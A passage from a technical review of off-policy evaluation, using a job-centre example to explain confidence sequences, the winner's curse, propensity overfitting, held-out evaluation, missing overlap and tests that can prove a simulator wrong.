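If the outcome is a harm, such as eviction, the agency needs an *upper* bound, and capping would make that bound too low. The analyst can instead calculate a lower bound on the share of people who are *not* evicted and subtract it from 1. The normal approximation is also riskier for harms. When large weights are rare, the estimate and its standard error both tend to be too low, so a lower bound is usually safe, but an upper bound will be too low more often than intended.

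### Checking the log more than once

Suppose the job centre recalculates its lower bound every month and switches policy as soon as the bound is above zero. Each check has a chance of error. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the total error rate was at most twice the rate for one check. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to k times the rate for k checks. With 12 monthly checks at 5 per cent each, the total error rate is therefore guaranteed only to be at most 60 per cent.

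A *confidence sequence* keeps the total error rate at 5 per cent however often the analyst checks. Karampatziakis and colleagues explain it as a series of bets. A sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the new policy is no better than the old one. After t clients, the sceptic's wealth is

Kₜ = Πᵢ (1 + λᵢDᵢ),

where the stake λᵢ may depend only on earlier clients and must be small enough that the wealth can't become negative. If the claim is true, the bets don't favour the sceptic, and by a result called Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, the centre can switch, whenever that happens. To bound the size of the gain, the analyst repeats the calculation for each possible gain v, with Dᵢ − v in place of Dᵢ, and rules out every value for which the wealth has reached 20.

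The best constant stake for the job centre's log is about 0.0123. The sceptic's wealth then grows by 4.9 per cent for each client who found work after the new policy's choice of action, and shrinks by 1.2 per cent for each who found work after the other action. After 10,000 clients the wealth is 3.4, short of 20. At this rate it would reach 20 after about 24,600 clients, compared with 11,400 for a single check using the normal approximation. An analyst wouldn't know the best stake in advance and so would need more clients.

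Karampatziakis and colleagues call this use of the method "gated deployment", and tested it on an image-classification task recast as a decision problem. The new policy was better by about 17 percentage points, and the confidence sequence showed that it was better after 657 logged decisions, at a 1 per cent error rate. A live experiment needed only 440 decisions, but it had to use the new policy before anyone could tell whether that policy was worse.

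Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend the method to logs in which the old policy changed in response to earlier results. Their version doesn't require a known maximum weight and can use an outcome model, such as a simulator, to reduce variance. An accurate model makes the bounds narrower in large logs but can make them wider in small ones. All of these guarantees depend on correct propensities.

### Recent bounds and narrower questions

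Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, use betting to construct a lower bound that doesn't require a maximum weight or a tuned threshold. The bound averages the wealth from all possible constant stakes, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one. They prove that choosing among policies with this bound gives a better guarantee than earlier methods, and it also performed better in their experiments.

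On the job centre's log, this bound is about 0.376, slightly worse than empirical Bernstein's 0.383. It is better when large weights are possible but rare. Adding the 20 hard-to-reach clients would barely change it, but would make the uncapped empirical Bernstein bound useless. For the self-normalised estimator, *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities* (2019) derives a lower bound that also works without a maximum weight or a cap.

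Other recent work predicts individual outcomes instead of averages. Taufiq's thesis develops *conformal* intervals, which contain a new person's outcome under the target policy with a chosen probability and adapt to that person's circumstances. The basic guarantee holds on average over all the logs that might have been collected. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) strengthens it so that, with high probability, it holds for the particular log the analyst has. Such intervals could help with an outcome like earnings, where a policy might raise the average but expose some people to large losses. They help little with a yes-or-no outcome such as finding a job, because the interval will usually include both answers.

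*Design-based* intervals ask what would have happened to the people in the log if the new policy had applied to them. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, use them to evaluate an algorithm for placing refugees in American towns and cities. They treat the refugees, the outcome model and the new placements as fixed, and only the original placements as random. For the doubly robust estimator, the estimated variance is

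(1/N²) Σ (1 − πᵢ) [ (Yᵢ − μᵢ) / πᵢ ]²,

where the sum covers people whose original placement matches the new one, πᵢ is the probability of that placement, and μᵢ is the predicted outcome.

Setting every μᵢ to zero gives the variance for plain weighting. At the job centre, the standard error of the estimated value falls from 1.39 to 1.30 percentage points, because the calculation no longer allows for differences between these clients and future ones. The resulting interval is suitable for judging past decisions but too narrow for predicting next year's results.

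Most, but not all, of the refugee-matching intervals exclude zero. One doubly robust analysis estimates a 9.6 percentage point gain in employment, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6. The formula also treats each person's placement as independent, but families move together, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### How often the intervals miss

In the benchmark of targeting under a budget, Li measured how often 95 per cent bootstrap intervals contained the true value, using the datasets where that value was known exactly. The columns show which score the logging policy used.

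| Estimator | All logs | The target policy's own | A rival model's | Unrelated to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 89% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Doubly robust | 95% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Plain weighting | 96% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Self-normalised | 98% | 99% | 99% | 96% |

The direct method's intervals are too narrow because they omit uncertainty in the outcome model, which the bootstrap did not refit when it resampled the finished predictions. Coverage for plain weighting also fell to 89 per cent when the logging policy was sharpest and used an unrelated score. The self-normalised intervals were more reliable partly because they were wider, typically 20 per cent of the policy's value compared with 12 per cent for the direct method.

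These results come from exact propensities and an outcome model fitted to the same log. An interval based only on the job centre's simulator would almost never contain the true value of 0.425.

Taufiq distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the log grows, from uncertainty about cause and effect, which may remain even with unlimited data. In the confounded version of the job centre's log, the lower bound on the gain is 2.3 points, already above the true gain of 2.0, and a larger log would raise the bound further.

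The intervals also can't account for changes after the log ends. Thomas and colleagues note in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes over time. Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow conditions to drift while the log is collected, but the result then describes the policy's average value over that period only.

A different problem arises when the records contain no examples of an action the new policy would take. Suppose the centre had never coached anyone of type A. Plain weighting would count their missing outcomes as zero and estimate the new policy's value at 0.225. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* proves that a lower bound based on this estimate is still valid, but that bound is too low to be useful. The usual upper bound, about 0.24, would fall below the true value of 0.425. The doubly robust estimator would use the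 simulator's 0.60 for type A and give 0.525. Its two-sided 95 per cent interval, from 0.51 to 0.54, would be narrow but would also exclude the true value.

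## Keeping the check separate from the training

A 95 per cent lower bound has its stated error rate only if nobody used the log to choose the policy. But many agencies have a single log and use it to fit the simulator, choose the policy that scores best, and estimate that policy's value, so the same chance patterns in the records influence every step.

Suppose a job centre sorts 10,000 clients into 100 groups of 100 by age and occupation, then coaches a randomly chosen half of each group and sends letters to the other half. Everyone has a 40 per cent chance of finding work with either action. The simulator uses the recorded job rate for each group and action as its prediction. Each rate comes from 50 clients and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so one action usually looks better by luck. A policy that gives every group its better-looking action has a simulated value of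 about 0.439.

Weighting the real outcomes also gives 0.439, because the simulator averaged those same outcomes. The doubly robust estimator gives 0.439 too, because the simulator's errors average zero on the records used to build it. Even the usual lower bound is above 0.42, although the policy's true value is 0.40. On new clients, the estimate would average 0.40.

### The winner's curse

The upward bias in the estimated value of a policy chosen because its estimate was high is called the *winner's curse*. It arises even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. Take 100 policies, all truly worth 0.40, whose estimates have independent standard errors of 0.014. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best estimate will be about

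0.40 + 2.5 × 0.014 = 0.435.

The ordinary lower bound for that policy is about 0.412. The chance that at least one of the 100 lower bounds exceeds 0.40 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. A shorter list only partly helps, since the best of 10 policies would still have an estimate of about 0.422.

Estimates from one log are usually correlated because similar policies match many of the same records. A correlation of 0.75 between every pair would halve the bias, but differences in precision increase it. If half of the policies had a standard error of 0.033, as in the thinner version of the job centre's log, the highest estimate would be about 0.474 and would nearly always come from that half. Choosing the highest estimate therefore favours policies for which the log contains little evidence.

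Picking the policy with the highest estimate is still reasonable when the policies really differ. If their true values had a standard deviation of 0.014, the same as the standard error, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average would be real. But the winner often isn't the best policy. In Li's benchmark, with six or seven candidates evaluated on one shared log, the direct method and plain weighting each picked the best one about a third of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a random choice.

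### Model errors that new data do not remove

New data remove the noise that training and evaluation share, but they don't remove errors that a model makes on every sample. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study the case where an analyst trains one model to choose the policy and a second model, on separate records, to evaluate it. If R(x, a) is the second model's prediction error, the bias in the direct method is

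E[ Σₐ π(a|x) R(x, a) ].

If both models overrate the same actions for the same people, the policy will choose those actions and the second model will confirm the choice.

In one of their examples, the outcome rises in a straight line with the size of a treatment up to, say, 99 per cent of the maximum, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight-line model fitted to unlimited randomised data has a typical error of less than 6 per cent of the best possible outcome. But because the line keeps rising, the model recommends the maximum treatment, where it predicts 99.5 per cent of the best possible outcome and the true outcome is zero. A second line fitted to other records would be identical, so it would not reveal the error.

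More flexible models can have a similar problem because of *regularisation*, a penalty on large coefficients that keeps estimates stable. Suppose a client's outcome depends on work experience but not on coaching, and nearly everyone in the log got a letter instead of coaching. The data then fit almost equally well whether experience affects everyone or only people who got a letter, and the penalty splits the estimated effect equally between the two. The model therefore underestimates how much inexperience hurts coached clients, and a policy based on it coaches everyone with below-average experience. If one standard deviation of experience improves the outcome by b, the model overestimates the policy's value by b / (2√(2π)), or about 0.2b. Bastani and colleagues prove that this bias can persist even as the model's average error on the logged data shrinks to zero.

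A search of *Management Science* found 55 papers from 2015 to 2024 that fitted a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 estimated the improvement from a model's predictions, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the decision. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. In a simulation of refugee placement where no policy could raise employment, the same practice produced apparent gains of around 60 per cent.

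Running the original job centre's simulator on new clients would likewise reproduce its errors. Correcting them takes real outcomes from held-out clients.

### Repeated attempts on the same log

Held-out records stop being an independent check once results from them influence the next policy. A team might train a policy, find that its lower bound is too low, adjust the simulator's prompt and try again. If 20 versions are no better than the old policy and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 5 per cent test is 64 per cent. The confidence sequences described earlier don't prevent this, because they account for adding records about one policy, not for revising the policy based on the same records.

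Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, tested what happens when many policies are scored on the same records. They trained policies on 1,000 simulated records and scored them by plain weighting on another 1,000. An automatic search tried 1,000 combinations of model type and settings to find the highest score. The score kept rising, but in one experiment the true value did not improve. In another, where the old policy was already good, the search chose a policy that scored substantially better than the old one but was significantly worse. Random search found lower scores in that experiment but a better policy than the automatic search did.

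Their explanation takes three steps. Write θ* for the truly best option and θ̂ for the one with the highest score. In any log, θ̂ scores at least as high as θ*. The score of θ* is right on average, because θ* doesn't depend on the log. And the true value of θ̂ can't exceed that of θ*. Therefore

average score of θ̂ ≥ true value of θ* ≥ average true value of θ̂.

On average, the winning score is at least as high as the value of the best available policy, and the chosen policy's value is no higher than that. Saito and Nomura propose searching on a more conservative score and keeping policies closer to the old one. In their experiments, this worked better when the ordinary search failed badly.

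### Policies trained on the evaluation score

Developers sometimes train a policy directly on an importance-weighted score, or train the underlying model on that score, as in some forms of decision-focused learning. Training can then raise the score by exploiting the estimator's errors instead of improving decisions.

Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this *propensity overfitting*. In their example, the old policy chose among k actions with equal probability, and every outcome is 1 or 2 once the signs are reversed so that higher is better. If no two records have the same circumstances, a policy can copy the logged action in every case. Each weight is then k, so with 100 actions the estimated value is at least 100, although no policy can achieve more than 2. If 2 is subtracted from every outcome, the outcomes become −1 or 0, and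 a policy can get a perfect score of 0 by avoiding the logged action in every case, because all the weights are then zero.

The same thing can happen at the original job centre if a policy can use everything in a client's file to treat each client differently. It could take the logged action for the 4,050 clients who found work and the other action for everyone else. Plain weighting would estimate this policy's value at 0.825, and self-normalised weighting would estimate it at 1.00. The best policy in the example, coaching everyone, is worth 0.45.

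The average weight would reveal this trick, because it is 0.825 instead of 1, a gap of more than ten standard errors. The effective sample size would not reveal it, because it is 26 per cent of the log. That is higher than the simulator-trained policy's 20 per cent and far above the 1 per cent below which *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting an estimate. With a small change, the policy would pass the average-weight check too. If it also copies the logged action for 350 clients who didn't find work and each have a weight of 5, the weights average exactly 1 and both estimators give 0.825.

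Swaminathan and Joachims found propensity overfitting in all four classification datasets they tested. Training on the plain score gave average weights between 0.00 and 0.27 when errors counted as positive penalties, and between 1.2 and 5.4 when they shifted the same penalties below zero. Training on the self-normalised score kept the average weight between 0.82 and 0.98 and produced more accurate policies.

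In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), the same researchers had proposed penalising variance during training. For outcomes where higher is better, the training then maximises

V̂ − λ √(estimated variance / n),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages policies that depend on a few heavily weighted records. But a policy that avoids the whole log has zero variance, so the penalty doesn't discourage avoidance. As with clipping, developers also need to code outcomes so that zero is the worst possible result.

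*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that even with self-normalising, a new policy can raise its score by moving probability towards actions the old policy never took, because this shrinks the denominator.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) shows that a policy can also shift weight from one kind of person to another. Suppose a hospital's log contains both very sick and healthier patients. If a policy chooses treatments that the very sick patients did not receive, those patients get little or no weight. The estimate then mostly describes the healthier patients and looks good whatever the policy would do for the very sick. To prevent this, the weights would have to average 1 for each kind of patient, not just over the whole log.

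Separate training and validation records don't reliably expose this, because a policy can avoid the same kinds of patients in both. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill tested this on two versions of a simulated 30-month cancer treatment. They trained a policy with self-normalised weights and a variance penalty, then estimated its value on 1,000 validation histories. On a scale where random treatment scores 0 and the best policy found by experimenting directly in the simulator scores 100, the estimates were too high by 16 points in one version and 31 in the other. With only five runs of each version, the standard errors were 14 and 13 points.

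Their remedy allows an action for a person only if the log contains that action for someone similar. This changed the errors to −1 and +5 points, with standard errors of about 2, and also produced better policies. The method needs a good measure of similarity, which is harder to define for people's circumstances than for tumour measurements.

### Holding out data from the simulator as well

The simplest protection is to reserve records for evaluation before anyone fits a model. The analyst should split the log by person, or by family if relatives' outcomes are linked, so that the same case can't appear in both sets. The developers then use only the remaining records to fit the simulator, adjust its prompts and choose a policy. After they have fixed the policy, the analyst estimates its value only once on the reserved records.

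The evaluation records need to be held out from the simulator's training as well as from the policy search. Otherwise, the simulator's predictions can pass chance patterns in those records on to the policy. A language model may have been trained on published records, so cases that began after its training ended are safer.

Bastani and colleagues describe a stricter separation for evaluations that rely on a model. It uses four separate samples: one to train a model for choosing the policy, one to optimise the policy, one to train a model for evaluation and one to evaluate. When the propensities are known, the doubly robust estimator doesn't need an accurate evaluation model, so an analyst can accept a less precise one and keep more records for the final sample.

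The developers can still see who is in that sample, because only the actions and outcomes have to stay hidden (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*). Knowing who is in it is useful when a policy allocates a fixed number of places, because the choice for one client depends on who else is waiting.

Holding out data makes the estimate less precise. If the original job centre reserves half of its 10,000 records, the standard error of the new policy's gain rises from 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points. An agency can avoid this loss of precision if the developers built the simulator and chose the policy without using the log, because the whole log can then be used to evaluate that one policy.

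### Why cross-fitting the outcome model is not enough

*Cross-fitting* lets analysts use more of their data. They divide the log into, say, five parts, fit a model on four of them and use it to predict outcomes in the fifth, then repeat this until they have predictions for every part. In off-policy evaluation, they often cross-fit only the outcome model. This doesn't remove the winner's curse if the developers chose the policy using the whole log.

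Li tested this on eight datasets with known true values. When policies were chosen and scored on the same records, the doubly robust estimator overestimated their value by 6 to 39 per cent. Cross-fitting only the outcome model increased the bias by 16 to 36 per cent.

A single client shows why. Suppose a coin toss decided who got coaching, so that each matching record has a weight of 2. One coached client had a 40 per cent chance of finding work and did find it. An accurate model fitted without this client predicts 0.4, so the client contributes

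0.4 + 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.6

to the doubly robust estimate before averaging. A flexible model fitted with this client might predict 0.7, because the fit has partly absorbed the client's own outcome. The contribution is then 0.7 + 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.3. For a client who didn't find work, cross-fitting lowers the contribution instead. These differences cancel on average if the policy doesn't depend on the log. But a policy chosen from these records tends to match the clients who were lucky, so cross-fitting restores optimism that the overfitted model had partly hidden.

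The increase doesn't always occur. In the 100-group example, both versions give 0.439. When Li used different kinds of model for the policy and the evaluation, cross-fitting increased the optimism on four of five datasets and made almost no difference on the fifth.

In *policy-level splitting*, the developers repeat the whole learning procedure for each part of the log, using only the other parts, and the analyst scores the resulting policy only on the part left out. In Li's tests on eight datasets, this reduced the bias by 58 to 92 per cent. Seven of those datasets described the same people with different simulated outcomes, so the results are not eight independent confirmations. On three further datasets, from randomised trials, Li found no upward bias to remove.

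Policy-level splitting instead estimates how well the learning procedure tends to work. With five parts, the score is an average over five policies, each learned from 80 per cent of the data, and none of them is the policy that the agency would adopt. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, similarly prove that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other samples from the same population, not the error of the model fitted to the sample being used. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) notes that this model may be better or worse than the average.

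The difference was small in Li's two main tests. Policy-level splitting still removed 89 and 69 per cent of the error when its estimates were compared with the true value of the policy learned from all the data. The difference could be larger if small changes in the data lead to very different policies. An agency that wants to know the value of one particular policy should fix that policy and use a single held-out sample. Policy-level splitting is better suited to an agency that plans to relearn its policy every year, though the agency would have to refit the simulator for each part of the data.

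Bates and colleagues show that the usual confidence intervals from cross-validation can be far too narrow, because each record is used for both training and testing, so the errors in different parts of the data are correlated. They propose a nested form of cross-validation whose intervals had roughly the right coverage in many of their examples.

### Choosing from a list fixed in advance

An agency that wants to compare several policies on the evaluation records should first write down all of them, including versions it might later drop. The analyst can then correct for choosing among them, most simply by again dividing the error rate, this time by the number of candidates. With 100 policies, each lower bound gets an error rate of 0.05 per cent and lies 3.29 standard errors below its estimate. The best policy in the earlier example would have a lower bound of 0.435 − 3.29 × 0.014 = 0.389,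 which correctly leaves open the possibility that it is no better than the rest.

The agency can instead choose a winner on half of the records and evaluate it on the other half. This increases the standard error by a factor of √2, so the lower bound is 1.645 × √2 = 2.33 of the original standard errors below the estimate. Using all the records and dividing the error rate among five candidates gives the same distance. Splitting therefore puts the bound closer to the estimate only when there are more than five candidates, and it also makes the agency more likely to pick the wrong winner.

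Dividing the error rate is often too cautious because it doesn't account for how similar the candidates are or how far ahead the winner is. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduces the *zoom correction*, which adapts to the amount of selection bias and remains valid however the candidates' estimates are correlated. It can also give bounds for the best few candidates. But Bastani and colleagues warn that such corrections generally assume unbiased estimates. An analyst can therefore apply them to weighted real outcomes, but can't use them to correct the bias in a simulator's own scores.

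Developers can also take the later test into account when they choose a policy. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani and colleagues use a model fitted to training data to find policies with a good combination of expected gain and expected *z-score*, which is the gain divided by its standard error. Their method makes larger changes where the predicted benefit is large and the outcomes are less variable. Randomly mixing the new policy with the old one would not raise the z-score, because it would reduce the gain and the standard error by the same proportion.

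At the original job centre, the simulator-trained policy has a z-score of about 1.5, and the alternative that changes only type A's treatment has a z-score of about 4.7. The developers would have to find the alternative using training records or the simulator, before anyone looks at the evaluation outcomes. They would not have found it using the job centre's simulator alone, because the simulator also overstates the gain from switching type B to letters.

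## When the optimised policy leaves the logged behaviour

Held-out records come from the same programme as the rest of the log. If that programme never coached a certain kind of client, no split of the log contains the outcome of coaching such a client. A simulator-trained policy is likely to depend on these missing outcomes.

### Why a search favours rare actions

Modellers can correct a simulator only where they can compare its predictions with real outcomes. They will soon notice errors about actions the programme takes every day, but errors about actions staff almost never took can remain after repeated calibration. Optimisation selects policies with high predicted scores, whether or not anyone has checked the predictions, so it tends to favour actions whose benefits the simulator still overestimates.

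If 40 per cent of coached clients find work, a simulator fitted to the log will overestimate coaching's success rate by 10 percentage points or more in about 7 per cent of groups with 50 coached clients, and almost never in groups with 1,000.

A large simulated gain from an action that is rare in the logs may be real. With a yes-or-no outcome, changing 5 per cent of decisions can't move the overall rate by more than 5 percentage points, so a policy that repeats most of the old decisions can't be much better than the old one.

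### The job centre as coaching disappears

The job centre's original log, in which it coached 20 per cent of type A clients, was good enough to correct the simulator. The table shows what happens as that share falls and everything else stays the same. The new policy still coaches all type A clients and sends letters to all type B clients, and its true value stays at 0.425. Standard errors are in brackets.

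| Type A clients coached | Coached type A records | Effective sample size | Plain weighting | Self-normalised | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.425 (0.014) | 0.425 (0.011) | 0.425 (0.011) |
| 5% | 250 | 800 | 0.425 (0.022) | 0.425 (0.017) | 0.425 (0.018) |
| 1% | 50 | 190 | 0.425 (0.046) | 0.425 (0.036) | 0.425 (0.038) |
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 0.225 (0.010) | 0.450 (0.016) | 0.525 (0.008) |

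Down to 1 per cent, the estimates stay correct on average and only become noisier. At 1 per cent, 50 people represent half the population. The centre would need about 108,000 clients in its log to restore plain weighting to its original precision.

At zero, all three estimates are wrong, and more data would not help. Plain weighting gives 0.225 because it counts the missing outcomes as zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that this estimate is always too low by the average outcome of the missing actions, which here is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20.

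If outcomes are losses, the same omission makes a policy look too good. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, outcomes run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes actions absent from the log 60 per cent of the time, and each has an outcome of −1, its estimated value is −0.1, the same as the good policy's. Training on this estimate could pick the bad policy even with unlimited data.

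The self-normalised estimate of 0.45 is the job rate of type B clients who got a letter. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes type A from the calculation, which is the same as assuming that type A clients would do as well as type B clients under the new policy.

The doubly robust estimate is the most misleading of the three. It corrects the simulator's error for type B but keeps the simulator's uncorrected 0.60 for type A, where the centre needed a check. The result is (0.60 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.525. The old policy's value in this log is 0.395, so the new policy appears to gain 13 points when its true gain is 3.

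The usual warning signs also fail. The doubly robust standard error is smaller at zero than at 20 per cent, because a fixed prediction has replaced noisy outcomes for half the clients. The effective sample size rises from 190 to 1,000, because the formula leaves out people without a matching record. The average weight does reveal the gap, falling from 1 to 0.5. Analysts should also report how much of an estimate comes from predictions that no real outcome could correct, which here is 0.30 out of 0.525, or 57 per cent.

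Many public programmes have logs like the last row, because fixed eligibility rules decide who gets what. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of the problem: the old policy chose partly at random but never took certain actions, the old policy was fully deterministic, or some actions are new for everyone. No client in the log has received a new action, so the analyst cannot estimate its effect from the outcomes of similar clients who did.

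In practice, very rare actions are no better than missing ones. If the centre gave each type A client a 1 in 10,000 chance of being coached, the overlap condition would hold, but 61 per cent of logs this size would contain no coached type A client.

### How far apart two policies can be

Analysts can summarise the distance between the policies with the *chi-square divergence*,

χ² = E[w²] − 1,

where E is the average over cases that the old policy would produce. It is also the variance of the weights. If the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the divergence is zero. In a large log with full overlap, the effective sample size as a share of the log is about 1 / (1 + χ²). At the job centre, the divergence is 4 when coaching of type A is at 20 per cent, 51.5 at 1 per cent and infinite at zero.

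Li derives a limit that also works as a rule of thumb. If the old policy took the new policy's action with only a small probability ε for a share m of people, the effective share of the log is about ε/m. For the job centre, with ε at 1 per cent and m at one half, that gives 0.01 / 0.5 = 2 per cent, close to the exact figure of 1.9 per cent.

The divergence can also be used to calculate the loss of precision over repeated decisions described earlier. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the weights at each step are independent and follow the same distribution, the value of 1 + χ² for T steps is the one-step value raised to the power T. With one decision a month, a policy that leaves an effective sample of 80 per cent of the log after one month would leave 7 per cent after twelve.

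A cleverer estimator can't avoid this loss. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* proves a lower limit for large logs in which people's circumstances vary so much that no two records are alike. Write σ² for the variance of individual outcomes and R for the highest average outcome considered possible. For any estimator, there is some pattern of outcomes for which the mean squared error is at least

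(E[w²σ²] + E[w²R²]) / 700n.

Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator match this limit up to a constant factor. The 700 makes the guaranteed minimum too small to be a useful forecast of the error. The result matters because the limit depends on the squared weights, so no estimator can avoid their effect on the error without assuming something about the outcomes.

When there are only a few kinds of people and each has many records, the second term disappears but the first remains. Plain weighting then has an avoidable extra error, as *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) showed for the simplest case. At 1 per cent coaching, the doubly robust estimator would have a standard error of 0.036 even with a perfect simulator, because the job rate of 50 people is uncertain by 7 points and counts for half of the estimate.

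### Reporting a range

If the log contains no outcomes for part of the policy, the analyst can report the range of values consistent with the data. The range combines an ordinary estimate for the people whose action under the new policy appears in the log with the lowest and highest possible outcomes for everyone else. The economist Charles Manski introduced such worst-case bounds in 1990.

At the job centre, type B clients contribute 0.225 to the policy's value. The total would be 0.225 if every coached type A client stayed unemployed and 0.725 if they all found work. The width of this range is the share of people without records multiplied by the range of possible outcomes. Sampling error extends the range by 1.7 points at each end, using 95 per cent one-sided limits.

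This range contains the true value but doesn't show whether the new policy is better than the old one, because the gain could be anywhere between −17 and +33 points. Worst-case bounds are more useful when few people lack records. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) develops a version for individual treatments that doesn't require knowing beforehand who lacks overlap. It treats the effect on everyone beyond a propensity threshold as unknown, and is informative when that group is small relative to the treatment's effect on the others. If type A were 2 per cent of clients instead of half, the job centre's range would be 2 points wide.

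An analyst can sometimes compare two policies exactly without knowing the value of either. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026), which studies policies for selecting tools, shows that this is possible when the policies agree in every case that the log doesn't cover. Suppose one policy coaches all type A clients and sends letters to all type B clients, while another also coaches type A but treats type B as before. The unknown result for type A is the same under both policies, so the second is better by 2 points overall.

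### Narrower ranges from smoothness

To narrow the range further, the analyst needs an assumption about people without records. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that similar people have similar average outcomes under the same action. They choose a measure of distance d between people and a limit L on how fast the average outcome can change with distance. If μ(x′) is the average outcome for a recorded kind of person x′, then the average for an unrecorded kind x must lie between

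μ(x′) − L·d(x, x′) and μ(x′) + L·d(x, x′).

Every recorded kind of person gives such a range, and the analyst keeps only the values that fall in all of them. Khan and colleagues prove that, in large samples, these bounds are the narrowest the assumption allows.

Of the coached type B clients in the job centre's records, 50 per cent found work. If the distance between the types is 1 and L is 0.15, type A's job rate with coaching would be between 0.35 and 0.65. The new policy's value would then be between 0.40 and 0.55, which is above the old policy's 0.395.

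The figure of 0.15 comes from the 15-point difference between the two types when they get letters, but the difference might be larger with coaching. Khan and colleagues advise working out how large L could be before the conclusion changes, then judging whether a value that large is plausible, rather than committing to one value of L. Here the limit is 0.16, which leaves almost no margin above 0.15.

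Another option is to assume which type of client does better after coaching. Type B clients find work more easily than type A clients after a letter. If the same is true after coaching, coached type A clients' job rate can't exceed 0.50 and the policy's value can't exceed 0.475. This would rule out the doubly robust estimate of 0.525 without any record of a coached type A client.

Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen articles at random. They kept only the visits that matched a more selective policy, then estimated the click rate of less selective policies that would show some users articles missing from the reduced log. Estimates based only on a model's predictions were too high. With L set to 1, the smoothness bounds were 73.5 per cent narrower than the worst-case bounds when 16.8 per cent of visits lacked overlap,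 and 91.5 per cent narrower when 4.3 per cent did.

These ranges leave out sampling error, which can matter a lot. In a second test, with simulated decisions on a biological dataset, even the worst-case range contained the true value, to within 0.01, in only 75 per cent of samples of 1,000 records. With 10,000 records, it did so in 99 per cent of samples.

The assumption is most useful when the missing cases closely resemble recorded ones. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) used it to evaluate ways of matching reviewers to papers at two computer science venues. The median distance from an unrecorded pair of reviewer and paper to the nearest recorded one was below 0.002, so even a large L narrowed the range considerably. The distances would be much larger for people under 25 if a programme had excluded all of them. Khan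 and colleagues warn that the bounds also become loose when records contain very many variables, because most people are then far apart, or when the variables are categories, such as the job centre's types.

### Trying to prove the simulator wrong

Another approach is to test the simulator itself. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* why no test on the log alone can certify that a simulator predicts the effects of actions correctly. Even an unlimited log is compatible with many outcomes for the actions people did not receive. Certification would be possible where overlap holds if we assumed no confounding, but that assumption is often doubtful.

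Proving a simulator wrong requires much weaker assumptions. For any action, the analyst uses the real outcomes of people who received it and fills in first the lowest and then the highest possible outcome for everyone else. This gives a range for the average outcome if everyone had received the action. If the simulator's average falls outside that range by more than chance could explain, the simulator is wrong, however strong the hidden confounding. The width of the range, as a fraction of the gap between the lowest and highest possible outcomes, is the share of people who did not receive the action.

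In the job centre's original log, 80 per cent of type A clients got a letter, and 30 per cent of those found work. The job rate if all type A clients had got a letter must therefore lie between 0.24 and 0.44, so a simulator's prediction of 0.50 would fail the check. Only 20 per cent received coaching, so the range for coaching is much wider, from 0.08 to 0.88. The simulator's prediction of 0.60 passes even though it is 20 points too high. If the centre had coached no type A clients, the range would be 0 to 1 and every prediction would pass.

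Few people receive the whole of any given sequence of actions, so the range is usually very wide. Cornish and colleagues narrow it by looking at subgroups defined by what happened during the sequence, such as patients whose blood pressure was low after the first hour. People in a well-chosen subgroup may be much more likely to have received the whole sequence.

They used this method to test the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against the records of 11,677 patients with sepsis in intensive care. The records covered the first four hours of treatment with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers used 5 per cent of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses and the rest to test them, correcting for the number of tests. They rejected at least one hypothesis for 10 physiological quantities. Pulse's values were consistently too low for blood chloride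 and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose.

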